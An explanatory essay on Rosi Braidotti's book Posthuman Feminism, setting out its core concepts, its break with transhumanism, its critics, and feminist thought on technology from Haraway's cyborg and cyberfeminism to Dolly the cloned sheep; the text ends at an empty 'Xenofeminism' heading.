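# Rosi Braidotti's Posthuman Feminism on digital technology and AI

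## The book, its author and its main terms

*Posthuman Feminism* is a work of feminist philosophy by Rosi Braidotti, who holds Italian and Australian citizenship and taught for more than thirty years at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Polity, a British academic press, published it in the United Kingdom in November 2021 and in the United States in February 2022. "Posthuman" refers here to the present situation, in which people can no longer take for granted what a human being is. According to the publisher's flyer, Braidotti claims that scholars of the posthuman have neglected feminist theory, although feminists were among the first to take up the subject. Technology appears throughout the book because Braidotti counts it among the forces changing what people are.

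According to her Utrecht University profile, *Prof. dr. Rosi Braidotti*, Braidotti came to Utrecht in 1988 as its founding professor in women's studies and retired in 2022. She had earned her doctorate in Paris. In *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), the text of two lectures at Yale, she names Michel Foucault, Luce Irigaray and Gilles Deleuze as her teachers there and credits them with her lasting distrust of the idea that a person has a single, fixed identity. In her early books, she replaced that idea with a "nomadic" subject, a self that changes with its body, its place and its relations to others.

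*Posthuman Feminism* completes a trilogy. The first book, *The Posthuman* (2013), opens with the remark that not everyone can say with certainty that they have always been human, since some people do not count as fully human even now. In the second, *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019), Braidotti asks how the posthuman condition affects the self, research and the academic humanities. The third emphasizes the feminist sources of this thinking. Utrecht University's list of her publications also includes a later article, *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025).

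### Where technology sits in the book

Braidotti's *Posthuman Feminism* has two parts and a short epilogue called "Get a Life!" Part I, on posthuman feminism as critique, has three chapters and takes up about 90 pages. In it, Braidotti examines inherited ideas of the human and the feminisms that developed alongside them. Part II, on posthuman feminism as creation, has four chapters and takes up about 130 pages. There she gathers theorists, artists and novelists who have imagined alternatives.

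Technology first becomes a main subject in chapter 2, where Braidotti examines how capitalism has changed and how liberal and socialist feminists have interpreted the change. One subheading there, "The Transhumanist Delusion", signals her criticism of the movement to upgrade human beings. Chapter 5, "Technobodies: Gene- and Gender-editing", has the most on technology, covering the cyberfeminists of the 1990s, feminist studies of science, Dolly the cloned sheep, disability and the politics of the placenta. Rodriguez-Muguruza (2022), in *Review of Rosi Braidotti's, Posthuman Feminism*, highlights the chapter's idea of a "double pull": technology seems to dissolve the body into information, and then grounds it again in a different form. Chapter 7 turns to speculative fiction, with subheadings on feminist techno-utopianism, Afrofuturism and "intergalactic feminism", and ends with the race for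 raw materials in remote regions and in outer space.

The book has no chapter or subheading about artificial intelligence. Braidotti did the last of her research at Cambridge in autumn 2019 and wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year after the British edition. She lists genomics, neural science, robotics, nanotechnology and information networks as the technologies that are redefining the human.

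Braidotti gives biology more room, but even there she offers little detail. In *Get a Life!*, an otherwise warm review, Shildrick (2023) is surprised that Braidotti says so little about bioscience and finds that, except on surrogacy, the official story of biomedicine "gets a pass". Braidotti makes an argument about what technology does to the idea of the human, and about who benefits, but does not explain how particular technologies work.

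### Humanism, anthropocentrism and the two words that sound alike

Braidotti uses "humanism" to mean the European tradition that takes a rational, autonomous "Man" as the measure of all humans. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests concern for human welfare or a life without religion. The tradition's emblem is Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a well-proportioned male body inside a circle and a square. In a 2020 essay on the pandemic, Braidotti describes this supposedly universal figure as male, white, European in outlook, heterosexual, able-bodied, urban and a speaker of the standard language. The less a person fits this description, the weaker their claim to the rights and protections that go with being human, so she argues that "human" has worked more as a graded membership than as the name of a species.

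Early in the book, Braidotti says that humanism needs critical review, not disposal. The same tradition gave women, workers and colonised peoples the language of equality in which they demanded their rights. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, goes further, arguing that critics of European humanism belong to the tradition they criticise and that its strengths include the habit of criticism.

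Anthropocentrism is the separate belief that humans stand apart from other beings and rank above them. A person can give up one belief and keep the other. For example, a campaigner who insists that every human being has equal rights has widened humanism's "Man", but may still think of animals and forests as resources. Braidotti therefore treats the critiques of humanism and anthropocentrism as separate lines of thought with separate histories. Susen traces the critique of humanism mainly to philosophy, history and literary and cultural studies, and the critique of anthropocentrism to fields such as environmental research, robotics, genetics and the study of digital media.

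Braidotti's vocabulary shifts slightly in the Yale lectures, where "posthumanism" covers only the critique of "Man" and "post-anthropocentrism" covers the critique of human supremacy. The two critiques meet in the posthuman turn. Other scholars commonly use "critical posthumanism" for both, and this wider sense is more useful because Braidotti's position always includes both.

Transhumanism is almost identical in name to posthumanism, but its aim is nearly the opposite. Transhumanists want to enhance human minds and bodies through technology, and some hope eventually to leave biology behind. Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that the terms get confused because transhumanists also speak of "the posthuman", by which they mean the improved being at the end of this process. Critical posthumanists use the word to reopen the question of what being human means. Braidotti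 rejects the transhumanist programme, chiefly because she thinks it reduces the person to a brain.

An implant that improves memory shows how the three outlooks differ. A humanist would ask whether the patient chose it freely and still directs her own life. A transhumanist, the only one of the three who looks forward to a new kind of being, would welcome it and ask how soon a better version will arrive. A critical posthumanist would ask whose memory set the standard for "improved", who can afford the device, what the firm does with the recordings, and which animals and mines its development relied on.

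### The posthuman convergence

Braidotti calls the present the "posthuman convergence", meaning that three changes are happening together and reinforcing one another. Socially, wealth and access to technology are becoming more unequal. Environmentally, species are dying out, the climate is heating and new epidemics are spreading. Technologically, the life sciences, robotics and digital networks are altering what a human being is and can do. She borrows the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the excitement over new machines and "Sixth Extinction" for the dread of mass extinction, and says people now live with both extremes at once.

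In her Yale lectures, Braidotti illustrated the definition with a photograph of the greenhouses at El Ejido in Spain, which look like a station on the moon. Unregistered migrants, moving from site to site with the harvest, pick most of the produce. Braidotti objects that a study of agricultural technology that left out the pickers, or a study of migration that left out the technology, would miss how the place works.

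The pandemic is her other main case. In the 2020 essay she calls COVID-19 a man-made disaster, caused by human interference with animals and their habitats, which hit people who were already badly off hardest and then made everyone more dependent on digital technology. Her claim about the cause is less certain than she allows, since scientists had not settled the origin of the virus when she wrote. The rest of her argument does not depend on that claim, because the virus did strike unequally, and work, school and friendship did move onto the platforms of a few large companies.

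Braidotti sees all three changes as driven by what she calls advanced capitalism, an economy that makes money from data, knowledge and living matter as well as from labour and goods. In *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016) she wrote that information had become the true capital, giving Facebook as an everyday example, and that companies and states mine it to sort people into targets for investment and categories of risk. She also observed that humans have, in a sense, already lost their unique status in this economy, which trades in seeds, cells, animals and human profiles alike and treats them all as disposable. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that ending humans' privileged status will by itself lead to a kinder world, as Braidotti acknowledges when she writes that "the posthuman is not post-power."

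### Zoe, geo, techno

Instead of as "Man", Braidotti describes people with the compound zoe/geo/techno. *Zoe* is a Greek word for life, and she uses it for the life that runs through all living things, in contrast to *bios*, the portion that philosophers traditionally reserved for humans. *Geo* stands for the earth and *techno* for technology. Braidotti argues that every subject is bound up with all three.

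A phone illustrates what she means, though the example is not hers. The person holding it has a living body that tires, needs sleep and depends on food crops and gut bacteria, which is the zoe side. The battery and circuits contain lithium, cobalt and other minerals that somebody mined in a particular place, and the electricity that charges the phone has its own source and emissions. The software stores the user's memories, suggests what to look at next and sends a record of the response to a company. Braidotti's view is that the user was never independent in the way we ordinarily assume when we picture a person picking up a tool, and that a description of the user is incomplete if it leaves out the mine and the server.

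She concludes from this, as she told her Yale audience, that intelligence and thinking extend beyond humans, across living matter and self-organising technological networks. In the same passage, she defines thinking by the capacity to affect other things and be affected by them. This definition is broad enough to include a fungus, and it leaves open whether any computer reasons, understands or feels.

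### Two kinds of power, and an ethics built on one of them

The idea of a capacity to affect and be affected comes from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher. So does the distinction central to Braidotti's politics, between two Latin words that are both translated as "power" in English. *Potestas* is the power to dominate and restrict others, while *potentia* is the power to act, the force with which a being keeps going and does what it is able to do. Shildrick notes that Braidotti has used the pair throughout her work and thinks of *potentia* as what feminism has always contributed.

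A single device can involve both *potestas* and *potentia*. An employer who tracks delivery riders through an app exercises *potestas*. If the riders use the same phones to compare their pay and organise a strike, they increase their *potentia*. This is why Braidotti objects to either celebrating or condemning technology as such. She describes her leanings as "technophilic", meaning that the systems that confine people may also hold possibilities that nobody has yet used.

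Her affirmative ethics follows from the second kind of power. On her account, every living thing strives to persist and does so through its relations, since nothing survives alone. Whatever enlarges its ability to form relations is therefore good for it, and whatever blocks that ability is bad. Hatred, humiliation and despair are bad because they leave people cut off and unable to act, and Braidotti holds that they damage the person who inflicts them as well as the victim. The ethical task is to turn such states into a renewed ability to act, which people can only do together. Denouncing an injustice is part of the work, but it has to lead to building something. Her working criteria in the 2016 chapter include that the effort should be collective, not be for profit, and join theory to practice.

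Braidotti anticipates the charge that affirmation is mere cheerfulness, and answers that it begins from pain and works through it. A harder problem is that a gang or a nationalist party can also make its members feel stronger and more connected. Her reply has to be that such groups achieve closeness by shutting others out, so that their capacity for relations shrinks overall. This test is usable, but it is also a moral judgement about whom a community owes something to, and her argument depends on that judgement more than one would expect from her talk of energies and affects.

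### Who "we" are

Braidotti describes who is supposed to act together with a formula that she tried out at Yale, developed in *Posthuman Knowledge* and repeats throughout *Posthuman Feminism*: "we" are in this together, but we are not one and the same. "This" is the convergence. She puts "we" in quotation marks to warn that no such group exists yet and that people will have to form it.

Braidotti uses each half of the sentence to correct an error. The first is the claim, common among politicians and companies, that all humanity faces the climate crisis or technological change as one. She replies that the wealthiest tenth of the population produces half of all carbon emissions. Everyone is in danger, but people differ in how much they are to blame, how exposed they are and whether they can escape. With the other half, she answers those who, with reason, want no part of the common effort. In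 an interview with Harvard's Graduate School of Design, she describes women, LGBTQ+ people, colonised people and descendants of slaves who ask why they should care about a crisis of humanity when they "were never considered fully human". She respects the question and supports the politics that come from it, but says her own work has gone into building bridges.

It is fair to ask whether Braidotti's attempt to connect different positions will succeed. Herbrechter, who shares much of her outlook, worries that thinkers in her circle conflate individuality with individualism, and prefers to say that each being is singular without being exceptional. Rodriguez-Muguruza raises a more practical doubt. Braidotti brings Black, Indigenous, decolonial and queer feminisms into one project but sketches them only "in broad strokes", and some of these traditions may have good reason to stay separate until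 others properly understand the people they speak for.

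## Feminism as a forerunner of posthumanism, and the break with transhumanism

Braidotti gathers so many feminisms into one project because she counts them among the historical sources of posthumanism. Her argument starts from the figure humanists put at the centre of things.

### The "Man of Reason" and everyone else

Braidotti begins chapter 1 of the Polity edition by crediting humanists with helping to separate church from state and to secure freedom under the rule of law. They also expected science and technology to bring progress for all, but the human they had in mind was the "Man of Reason", a name Braidotti takes from a 1984 book by the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd. This man regulates himself by rational judgement and works on his own moral improvement, so he considers himself fit to govern other people. European empires relied on this supposed fitness to govern, because if reason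 was universal and Europeans had the most of it, they could present conquest as a kind of schooling.

For Braidotti, anyone who differs from the Man of Reason becomes "worth less than" him. She groups these others as sexualized (women and LGBTQ+ people), racialized (Black and Indigenous people) and naturalized (animals, plants and the earth). Her best illustration is the European museum, with its captive Africans, exotic birds, mermaids and Orientalized women. She remarks that these figures are plentiful and nameless, while there is only one "Man".

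Braidotti then argues, in a form of feminist standpoint theory, that people who fall short of the standard have a "unique vantage point" on it. A woman whom the law bars from voting, for example, knows exactly what one of the requirements for counting as fully human is, whereas a man who has always counted has little reason to ask. On this account, feminist, Black, Indigenous and queer thinkers were asking who counts as human, and trying out other answers, well before "the posthuman" became an academic subject.

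The inference is plausible, but it doesn't establish all that Braidotti needs. Excluded people can question the standard, but they can also demand to be let in, as many feminists have. Exclusion also gives people a motive to attack humanism's "Man", but no motive to attack human supremacy over other species. In *Cztery tezy na temat feminizmu po człowieku* (2019), the Polish translation of her 2017 essay "Four Theses on Posthuman Feminism", Braidotti acknowledges that gender, feminist and postcolonial studies sharpened the critique of humanism without necessarily giving up anthropocentrism. For the attack on human supremacy, she relies on a narrower group, mainly the ecofeminists and Indigenous thinkers in chapter 3 of *Posthuman Feminism*.

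The evidence for her dates is stronger. In the 2017 essay she finds explicit references to the posthuman in feminist books from the 1990s, including her own and those of Anne Balsamo and N. Katherine Hayles. Shildrick agrees with her that feminists had laid much of the groundwork by the early second wave, the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. But Chapter 1 also describes a long line of philosophers who lost faith in "Man", from Nietzsche through Frantz Fanon and Jean-Paul Sartre to Foucault. Technology had disillusioned several of them. Bertrand Russell attacked the scientific community's hypocrisy over nuclear weapons in 1961, and Michel Serres coined "thanatocracy" for a power that uses science for destruction.

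Braidotti's complaint about neglect fits the transhumanists best. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, wrote a history of the movement's ideas that starts with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. The Madrid philosopher Luisa Posada Kubissa, in *Transhumanismo, posthumanismo y feminismo. Rosi Braidotti y lo posthumano* (2024), lists 23 thinkers from it, all of them men. Munkittrick (2009), a fellow transhumanist, called Bostrom's essay essential reading in *On the Importance of Being a Cyborg Feminist* but said it neglected Donna Haraway, Judith Butler and Gayatri Spivak. Critical posthumanists have a better record. The entry on feminism at Critical Posthumanism, an online reference site, treats Haraway as one of the field's most important influences, although she reportedly has "no patience" with the word "posthuman". Braidotti does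 not separate the two camps when she accuses "mainstream posthuman scholarship" of neglect.

### Has feminism always been posthumanist?

Braidotti calls feminist theory "one of the precursors of the posthuman turn", and adds that the strands she means were not always the dominant ones. The claim that feminism has always been posthumanist appears in a popular summary of the book, but Braidotti does not make it. She also calls humanism the backbone of the campaign for women's emancipation, and three of the headings in chapter 1 are "Feminist Liberal Humanism", "Feminist Socialist Humanism" and "Feminist Black Humanism".

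Braidotti's main example is Simone de Beauvoir. In *The Second Sex* (1949), Beauvoir argued that men's dominance has let them take over the institutions that decide what counts as rational and moral, including science and technology. She denied that men dominate because they are more rational or more moral. Posthumanists still use this radical argument. But Beauvoir measured equality by the rights men already had, and as a socialist she thought a revolution would free the full potential of both women and men. Braidotti concludes that Beauvoir never doubted the model of the human itself and wanted to open it to those it excluded.

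The views of several Black and anticolonial thinkers are also hard to fit into a story in which exclusion leads to posthumanism. Fanon and his teacher Aimé Césaire saw humanism as an unfinished project that European violence had betrayed, and they wanted to finish it. Edward Said held that one could criticise humanism in the name of humanism. Paul Gilroy continues this line of thought today and keeps his distance from the posthuman because, he argues, people are still not all human in the same way or to the same degree. Braidotti reports these views with respect in the 2017 essay.

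In a 2017 essay, Braidotti wrote that "Feminism is not a humanism", a sentence quoted in Critical Posthumanism. Her argument in the essay is milder. She names Mary Wollstonecraft and Beauvoir as feminists who argued from a shared humanity, although her sentence, taken literally, would exclude them from feminism. She also calls feminism resolutely antihumanist only insofar as it rejects a Eurocentric humanism. By 2022 she had qualified the sentence itself in a chapter title, "Feminism Is Not (Only) a Humanism".

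The bracketed "only" is older than the book. Braidotti had already written "non è (solo) un umanesimo" ("is not (only) a humanism") in *Quattro tesi sul femminismo postumano*, an Italian version of the essay that she published while the English volume was still forthcoming. In the same text she declares feminism firmly antihumanist. She was using both wordings at about the same time, so the bracket reflects a hesitation that was there from the start rather than a change of mind.

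With the added word, Braidotti concedes that much of feminism was and is humanist, and that this was no mistake, because the appeal to a common humanity won real rights. The concession mostly concerns the past. Posada Kubissa quotes her as writing that today's feminism cannot be just an updated humanism and that present challenges require feminists to "disidentify" from humanism. On this view, feminists who still argue from human rights should move on from that approach.

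### Why transhumanism is a "delusion"

Transhumanists, like Braidotti, expect the human being to change, but she objects that they keep the humanist idea of the human that she wants to abandon. She takes their emblem, H+, short for "Humanity Plus", as evidence that they still belong to the humanist tradition. They add technology to the same human, who still owns himself and improves himself by reason, now with brain implants and a longer life. In chapter 2 she calls this hyper-techno-individualism.

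The word "delusion" covers a belief about bodies and a belief about selves. In the Spanish edition of *The Posthuman*, Braidotti dismissed the hope of transcending our present bodies as a "delirio". In *Posthuman Feminism*, she adds that transhumanists remain caught in a liberal illusion of the self as the centre of a political and economic project. If, as she argues with her zoe/geo/techno formula, every person is bound up with other life, the planet and technology, there is no inner core for an engineer to extract and upgrade. Her criticism is about what people think they would be improving with life extension or brain implants, and for whom. It does not show that these technologies will fail.

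Braidotti uses NASA as an example of how easily humanism's "Man" is carried into new settings. The agency put Leonardo's drawing of the well-proportioned man on badges for its astronauts, who took it into space. Braidotti also says the drawing was on the flag planted on the Moon in July 1969, but that flag was the Stars and Stripes. In chapter 2 she makes a similar criticism of successful women, since a chief executive, like an enhanced human, can do well by the standards of "Man" without changing them. As Rodriguez-Muguruza reads the chapter, some feminists have produced a paradoxical empowerment that relies on hyper-individualism and leaves the dominant idea of "Man" in place.

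Braidotti attacks transhumanism as a movement rather than particular people. The passages on it that Posada Kubissa quotes from chapter 2 name no individual transhumanist and do not mention superintelligence, the idea of an intellect far beyond the human. The Italian version of the essay does both. There Braidotti writes of "Oxford transhumanists" who want almost unlimited enhancement through brain–computer interfaces, under a programme called "super intelligence", and cites Bostrom. In the 2017 version, she makes the point only in a footnote, which places transhumanists within the Enlightenment project of emancipation through scientific progress. That description suits Bostrom's writing on enhancement, but as Posada Kubissa notes, he is also known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, which Braidotti does not discuss.

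Transhumanists have a serious reply. In 2005 Bostrom published a fable about a gigantic dragon, representing ageing, that tyrannises the planet until a king and his people fight it. Bostrom argues that our situation is ethically the same as theirs, so we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the decline that comes with age. There is little individualism in this story, since the people fight the dragon together and anyone who grows old would benefit. Not all transhumanists see themselves as uncritical enthusiasts, either. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* quotes Max More, a leading figure in the movement, who defines it as including the study of the "potential dangers" of these technologies. The book argues that More underplays his movement's faith, because a researcher who found that the dangers outweighed the benefits would seem to have left transhumanism behind.

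Bostrom's fable weakens the charge of individualism, but it does not answer Braidotti's other question, because a dragon is everyone's enemy and few enhancements are so clear-cut. Posada Kubissa, who is not a follower of Braidotti, makes the same point at length. She argues that "better" only has meaning by comparison with what a society regards as worse, and that more of a capacity is not always an improvement. She also asks which mental abilities the engineers would raise and who would benefit.

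### Which Enlightenment?

ArtReview's *Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer?* argues that Braidotti has no right to condemn transhumanists for drawing on the Enlightenment, because she draws on it too. It cites her admission in the book that relying on technology to perfect the embodied self brings queer and trans theories "paradoxically closer to the Enlightenment project". A trans woman who takes hormones and a transhumanist who takes a drug to slow ageing are both using medicine to change their bodies in line with a considered wish, so it is hard to call one deluded but not the other. The reviewer suspects that Braidotti picks the version of the Enlightenment she likes, and that doing so is itself very liberal.

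Braidotti's best answer is that she never proposed to discard the whole inheritance. A movement that keeps equality before the law and drops the Man of Reason is sorting through a mixed legacy, much as Said did, and people can do that together as well as individually. As for the two patients, she can say that the difference lies in whether the person is trying to get closer to the dominant standard or to live well outside it, not in the use of technology. The distinction is real but hard to apply, since some trans people want only to pass as ordinary men or women, and a transhumanist may want to become something very unusual.

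ArtReview also objects that the book contains little argument. Braidotti calls binary oppositions "instruments of power and governance", and the reviewer complains that she never explains why we should give up on binaries as such. The objection holds for her more sweeping statements, but in Chapter 1 she does use history to argue for a narrower conclusion. She discusses pairs in which one term ranks above the other, such as man and woman or European and native, and connects that ranking to the violence that followed against the people ranked lower. This is evidence against hierarchies, not against all two-sided distinctions. She could hardly do without such distinctions, since her own politics depends on the contrast between *potestas* and *potentia*.

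### Whose feminism is it?

Braidotti's feminism includes women, LGBTQ+ people, colonised and Indigenous peoples and people of colour, and extends its concern to animals and the planet. Posada Kubissa suspects that a movement with so many subjects no longer has one that could take up a clearly defined project of emancipation as its own. She thinks it drops central concerns, such as how many of the poor are women, and accepts disputed practices, such as surrogacy, without debate. Braidotti includes surrogacy among the technologies that are changing reproduction, and seems to celebrate the way they politicise and "queer" the reproductive body, although many feminists regard surrogacy as exploitation.

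Some of these criticisms rest on a hasty reading. Posada Kubissa finds a contradiction in wanting both to recognise many genders and to abolish gender identities, but in the introduction Braidotti lists these among the positions feminists hold and does not adopt them all. Posada Kubissa also reads the phrase "feminism by any other name" as an invitation to rename feminism. In English, the phrase echoes Juliet's line that a rose would smell as sweet by any other name, so it suggests that feminism stays the same whatever it is called. Braidotti does mention poverty, since her definition of feminism includes empowering "the dispossessed and impoverished", though she gives women's poverty no special place.

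Braidotti answers the central objection by arguing that feminism never had a single subject, but the objection survives. Feminists "have never been a homogeneous, unitary notion", she writes, and she counts it as an advantage of posthuman feminism that it has given up both the autonomous individual of liberalism and the privileged revolutionary subject of socialism. There is sense in this, since a migrant cleaner faces sexism and racism together, and a feminism concerned only with sexism would be of limited use to her. But the reply does not resolve conflicts such as those over surrogacy. The gay couple who want a child and the poor woman who would carry it both belong to Braidotti's "we", and her call for solidarity does not settle whose claim should prevail, whereas a movement with a narrower subject would at least have a starting point for deciding.

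Braidotti can defend keeping the name "feminism" by saying that feminists did much of the early work and deserve the credit. That is a good reason to include them in the history, but a weaker reason to use their name for a politics of species and planets. Posada Kubissa can reasonably see the book as one current of feminism, close to the one that followed Butler's *Gender Trouble* (1990), rather than as the future of the whole movement.

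### Responsibility, and the fear of "post"

Rehmann (2026) criticizes the antihumanism that Braidotti inherited from a Marxist position. In *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*, an essay for the journal *Historical Materialism*, he traces it from Louis Althusser through Foucault and Deleuze to Butler and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. He argues that all of them make the acting human subject disappear, and so let people off their responsibility at a time when ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist transhumanism" threaten everyone. The criticism applies to Braidotti indirectly, through her teachers Foucault and Deleuze.

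She has a good defence on responsibility. In "Four Theses", she describes antihumanism as detaching human agents from their claim to stand for all of humanity, in order to hold them to account for what they have actually done. Europeans, for example, have to answer for their colonial past and for how they treat migrants now. She has also criticised other posthumanists, from science and technology studies, for leaving out human subjectivity and losing their political analysis as a result. Her claim that nobody is really in charge of historical progress need not be an excuse, because a person can answer for a particular decision without having controlled the whole of history.

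The most personal objection comes from people who suspect that the "post" in posthumanism will cut short their own emancipation. They were never fully admitted to the category of the human, and philosophers now propose to move beyond it. Braidotti says in the introduction that she shares this concern, and she does not ask anyone to give up the struggle for recognition. In her view, the posthuman convergence calls into question the idea of the human that excluded these people, so they have a stake in what replaces it and knowledge that the debate needs. By "post" she means moving beyond the traditional understanding of the human while continuing to fight injustice.

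This clarifies what she means but does not entirely remove the fear, which is partly about timing. An asylum seeker facing deportation needs a court that recognises human rights now, whatever philosophers later decide about the human. Braidotti does not object to such an appeal, and her "(only)" leaves room for it. But Gilroy's reluctance to follow her is understandable, because people still waiting for the rights they were promised have more to lose if others stop making that promise.

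## Feminist thought on technology, from cyberfeminism to data feminism

In chapter 5 of *Posthuman Feminism*, Braidotti turns from the idea of the human to the human body, and to the feminists who asked how computers and laboratories were affecting it. She complains that mainstream scholars of the posthuman write so much about enhancement that they lose sight of the body. Polity's contents list shows 37 pages for the chapter and a dozen headings besides the conclusion, or about three pages per topic. One heading covers cyberfeminists and two cover feminist technoscience studies.

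At that pace Braidotti can only sketch, which helps explain the "broad strokes" that Rodriguez-Muguruza finds in the book. Rodriguez-Muguruza doubts that Braidotti can take over the core concepts of so many traditions without examining them first, but she also praises the book as a map that reconciles feminisms usually seen as conflicting. On technology, though, some of the conflicts are worth preserving, because feminists have disagreed about what machines can change and who has to bring that change about.

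### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, an American historian of science who trained as a biologist, published "A Cyborg Manifesto" in 1985. A cyborg is part organism and part machine. Many feminists of the time saw technology as a tool of male and military power and looked to nature for an alternative. Haraway agreed that technology served this power, which she called "the informatics of domination", but thought it was too late to go back to an untouched nature. She wanted feminists and socialists to help decide how bodies and machines would be joined.

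The artist Cornelia Sollfrank, in *Revisiting the Future*, judges that the cyborg's subversive potential "remained largely unexplored" and that the image instead fed old male fantasies of a perfect, controllable female body. Braidotti's cyborg is harder to turn into a fantasy. In *Between the No Longer and the Not Yet*, she counts both fighter pilots and the underpaid women and children in offshore factories as cyborgs. Both groups work at the pace of a machine, and the pilots could not fly without cheaply assembled components.

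Braidotti also takes from Haraway an insistence on responsibility. In a 2006 article, Braidotti reads Haraway as an heir to the French philosophers of the body and contrasts her with Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. Braidotti argues that Haraway, unlike Latour, still has a place for a subject who must answer ethically and politically for what she does. The two remained in conversation, and Braidotti thanks Haraway at the front of *Posthuman Feminism* for her "enlightening criticism".

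### VNS Matrix and Sadie Plant

VNS Matrix, a group of four Australian women artists, and the British cultural theorist Sadie Plant independently coined the word "cyberfeminism" in about 1991. VNS Matrix's *A Cyberfeminist Manifesto for the 21st Century* is a short, obscene poem in which the artists call themselves a virus and "saboteurs of big daddy mainframe". Monoskop's *Cyberfeminism*, an online directory, dates the manifesto to 1991 and traces its spread through art magazines the following year.

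The poem's best-known line calls the clitoris a direct line to the matrix. Plant, who often quoted it, explained that "matrix" is Latin for womb and that the line also refers to the communication networks people were connecting themselves to. Volkart, in *La fantasía ciberfeminista sobre el placer del cyborg*, thinks it matters more that the artists connected a female body directly to a cyberspace that was supposed to be immaterial.

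Plant turned the joke into a theory in a 1996 essay, quoted in a study guide from the online library Perlego. She defined cyberfeminism as an "insurrection" by the "goods and materials" that patriarchy had treated as its own. The reasoning is that women and machines had both served men as useful possessions, and networks now connect them to one another. On this view, as the connections multiply with nobody at the centre, men lose the control they thought they had.

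Paasonen (2018) objects that Plant answers the industry's fantasies of progress with "equally bent counter-fictions" instead of refuting them. In her view, Plant also moves the discussion from social and economic questions to metaphysical ones. This is a serious fault in a theory of liberation, because if the network frees women by its own growth, feminists have no particular reason to find out who owns it or who wired the circuit boards.

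### "Cyberfeminism with a Difference"

In March 1994, Plant and Braidotti both spoke at a London conference on the body in the virtual world. Braidotti set out a more sceptical cyberfeminism in *Cyberfeminism with a Difference* (1996). She distanced herself both from enthusiasts who expected to swap bodies in cyberspace and from those who mourned the decline of humanism.

Braidotti's examples of posthuman bodies are Dolly Parton, Elizabeth Taylor and Jane Fonda, women remade by surgery, exercise and television. All three are also rich and white, and she argues that artificial bodies do not abolish class or race. She makes the same argument about virtual reality using *The Lawnmower Man*, a film in which a scientist uses the technology to expand the mind of a man with a learning disability. The man sees God and then becomes godlike himself, but when he shares the experience with his girlfriend,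 she goes permanently insane. For Braidotti, this very old story about men's and women's minds, told with new equipment, proves that "it takes more than machinery" to change habits of thought.

She recommends parody as a way to resist this. The "riot girls" of punk music and the artists she admires exaggerate the roles assigned to women until the roles look absurd. Jenny Holzer, for instance, put lines such as "Money creates taste" on electronic signs built for advertising. Because parody can also simply repeat a stereotype, Braidotti says it gives women power only when its performers intend to undermine the code they are copying.

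Braidotti also predicted that the gap between men and women in using, programming and designing computers would keep widening. She was wrong about everyday use in rich countries, where women soon caught up, but closer to the truth about programming and design, where men still hold most of the jobs.

Braidotti's disagreement with Plant in the essay is mostly implicit. She ridicules male writers of cyberpunk, a genre of science fiction about hackers and corporations, for dreaming of dissolving into the matrix. She calls this a little boy's return to his mother, and says that women want "out of it and fast". She argues that European philosophy let men pose as pure mind and left women to be the body. Men who imagine leaving their bodies in cyberspace repeat that division, so "the last thing we need" is another myth of escape from the flesh. Plant's image of the network as a womb is happier, but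 a reader who accepts Braidotti's argument has reason to be wary of it too.

Much of this carried over into *Posthuman Feminism*. Its section "Cyberfeminists and Other Bad Girls" refers back to the "bad girls" of 1996. Monoskop lists an essay by Braidotti with the same title in a 2021 Italian book on women artists. The cover image of *Posthuman Feminism* is by Linda Dement, an artist whom Braidotti had cited in 1996 as wanting "a little less abstraction".

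### Technoscience studies and the double pull

Scholars use "technoscience" for science and technology treated as one enterprise, including the money and institutions behind it. Feminist technoscience studies has no single founding text, but Haraway's 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges" is the usual reference. Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from somebody in a particular place, even knowledge that seems to come from nowhere, such as a satellite picture. In her view, scientists who acknowledge their own position can be held accountable for what they see, and this makes them more objective. Braidotti drew on this argument in her 1996 essay and has kept it since. She and the Swedish scholar Cecilia Åsberg present technoscience studies as one of several fields that revise our picture of the posthuman, with the aim of learning "to get on better together".

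Feminists in this field have pursued two aims that seem to contradict each other. Some "de-naturalize" the body by showing that what people call natural, such as a woman's duty to bear children, is a product of history and technique. Others "re-naturalize" it by insisting that bodies are living matter and depend on other species and the earth. Rodriguez-Muguruza reports that Braidotti attributes the apparent contradiction to an overly simple idea of the body. Her "double pull" accommodates both aims, since technology detaches bodies from what used to count as natural and then grounds them again in new material conditions. Braidotti writes that posthuman bodies are "simultaneously exploded" and "reasserted as locations of powers, pleasures, and values".

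Her subheading for the main case is "De-naturalization Re-naturalized: Dolly the Sheep". Dolly, who lived from 1996 to 2003, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh took a cell from the udder of one ewe and fused it with an egg from a second, whose nucleus they had removed. A third ewe carried the embryo. Dolly had no father, and almost all her genes came from a single adult. In this first pull, descent from two parents, which had seemed a fact of nature, became optional, and a genome became something a technician could copy.

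The scientists who cloned Dolly made 277 attempts to get one live lamb. They needed a supply of eggs and wombs, and a biotechnology company backed the work because it wanted sheep that would produce medicines in their milk. Dolly had an ordinary sheep's body, which bore lambs after mating with a ram, developed arthritis and fell ill with a lung tumour. But she lived at a research institute as a valuable experiment and ended up stuffed in a museum, so she had not gone back to nature. The case interests feminists because cloning her took three females and no father.

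The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep named her after Dolly Parton because they had used a cell from an udder. Braidotti had used Parton to illustrate the posthuman body in the year the sheep was born.

The double pull is a good corrective to the view that life is pure information, but it is only as convincing as the biology behind it. Shildrick's complaint that the book contains too little bioscience is therefore a serious one, because the failed embryos, the egg donors and the investors show that the second pull is real.

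### Xenofeminism

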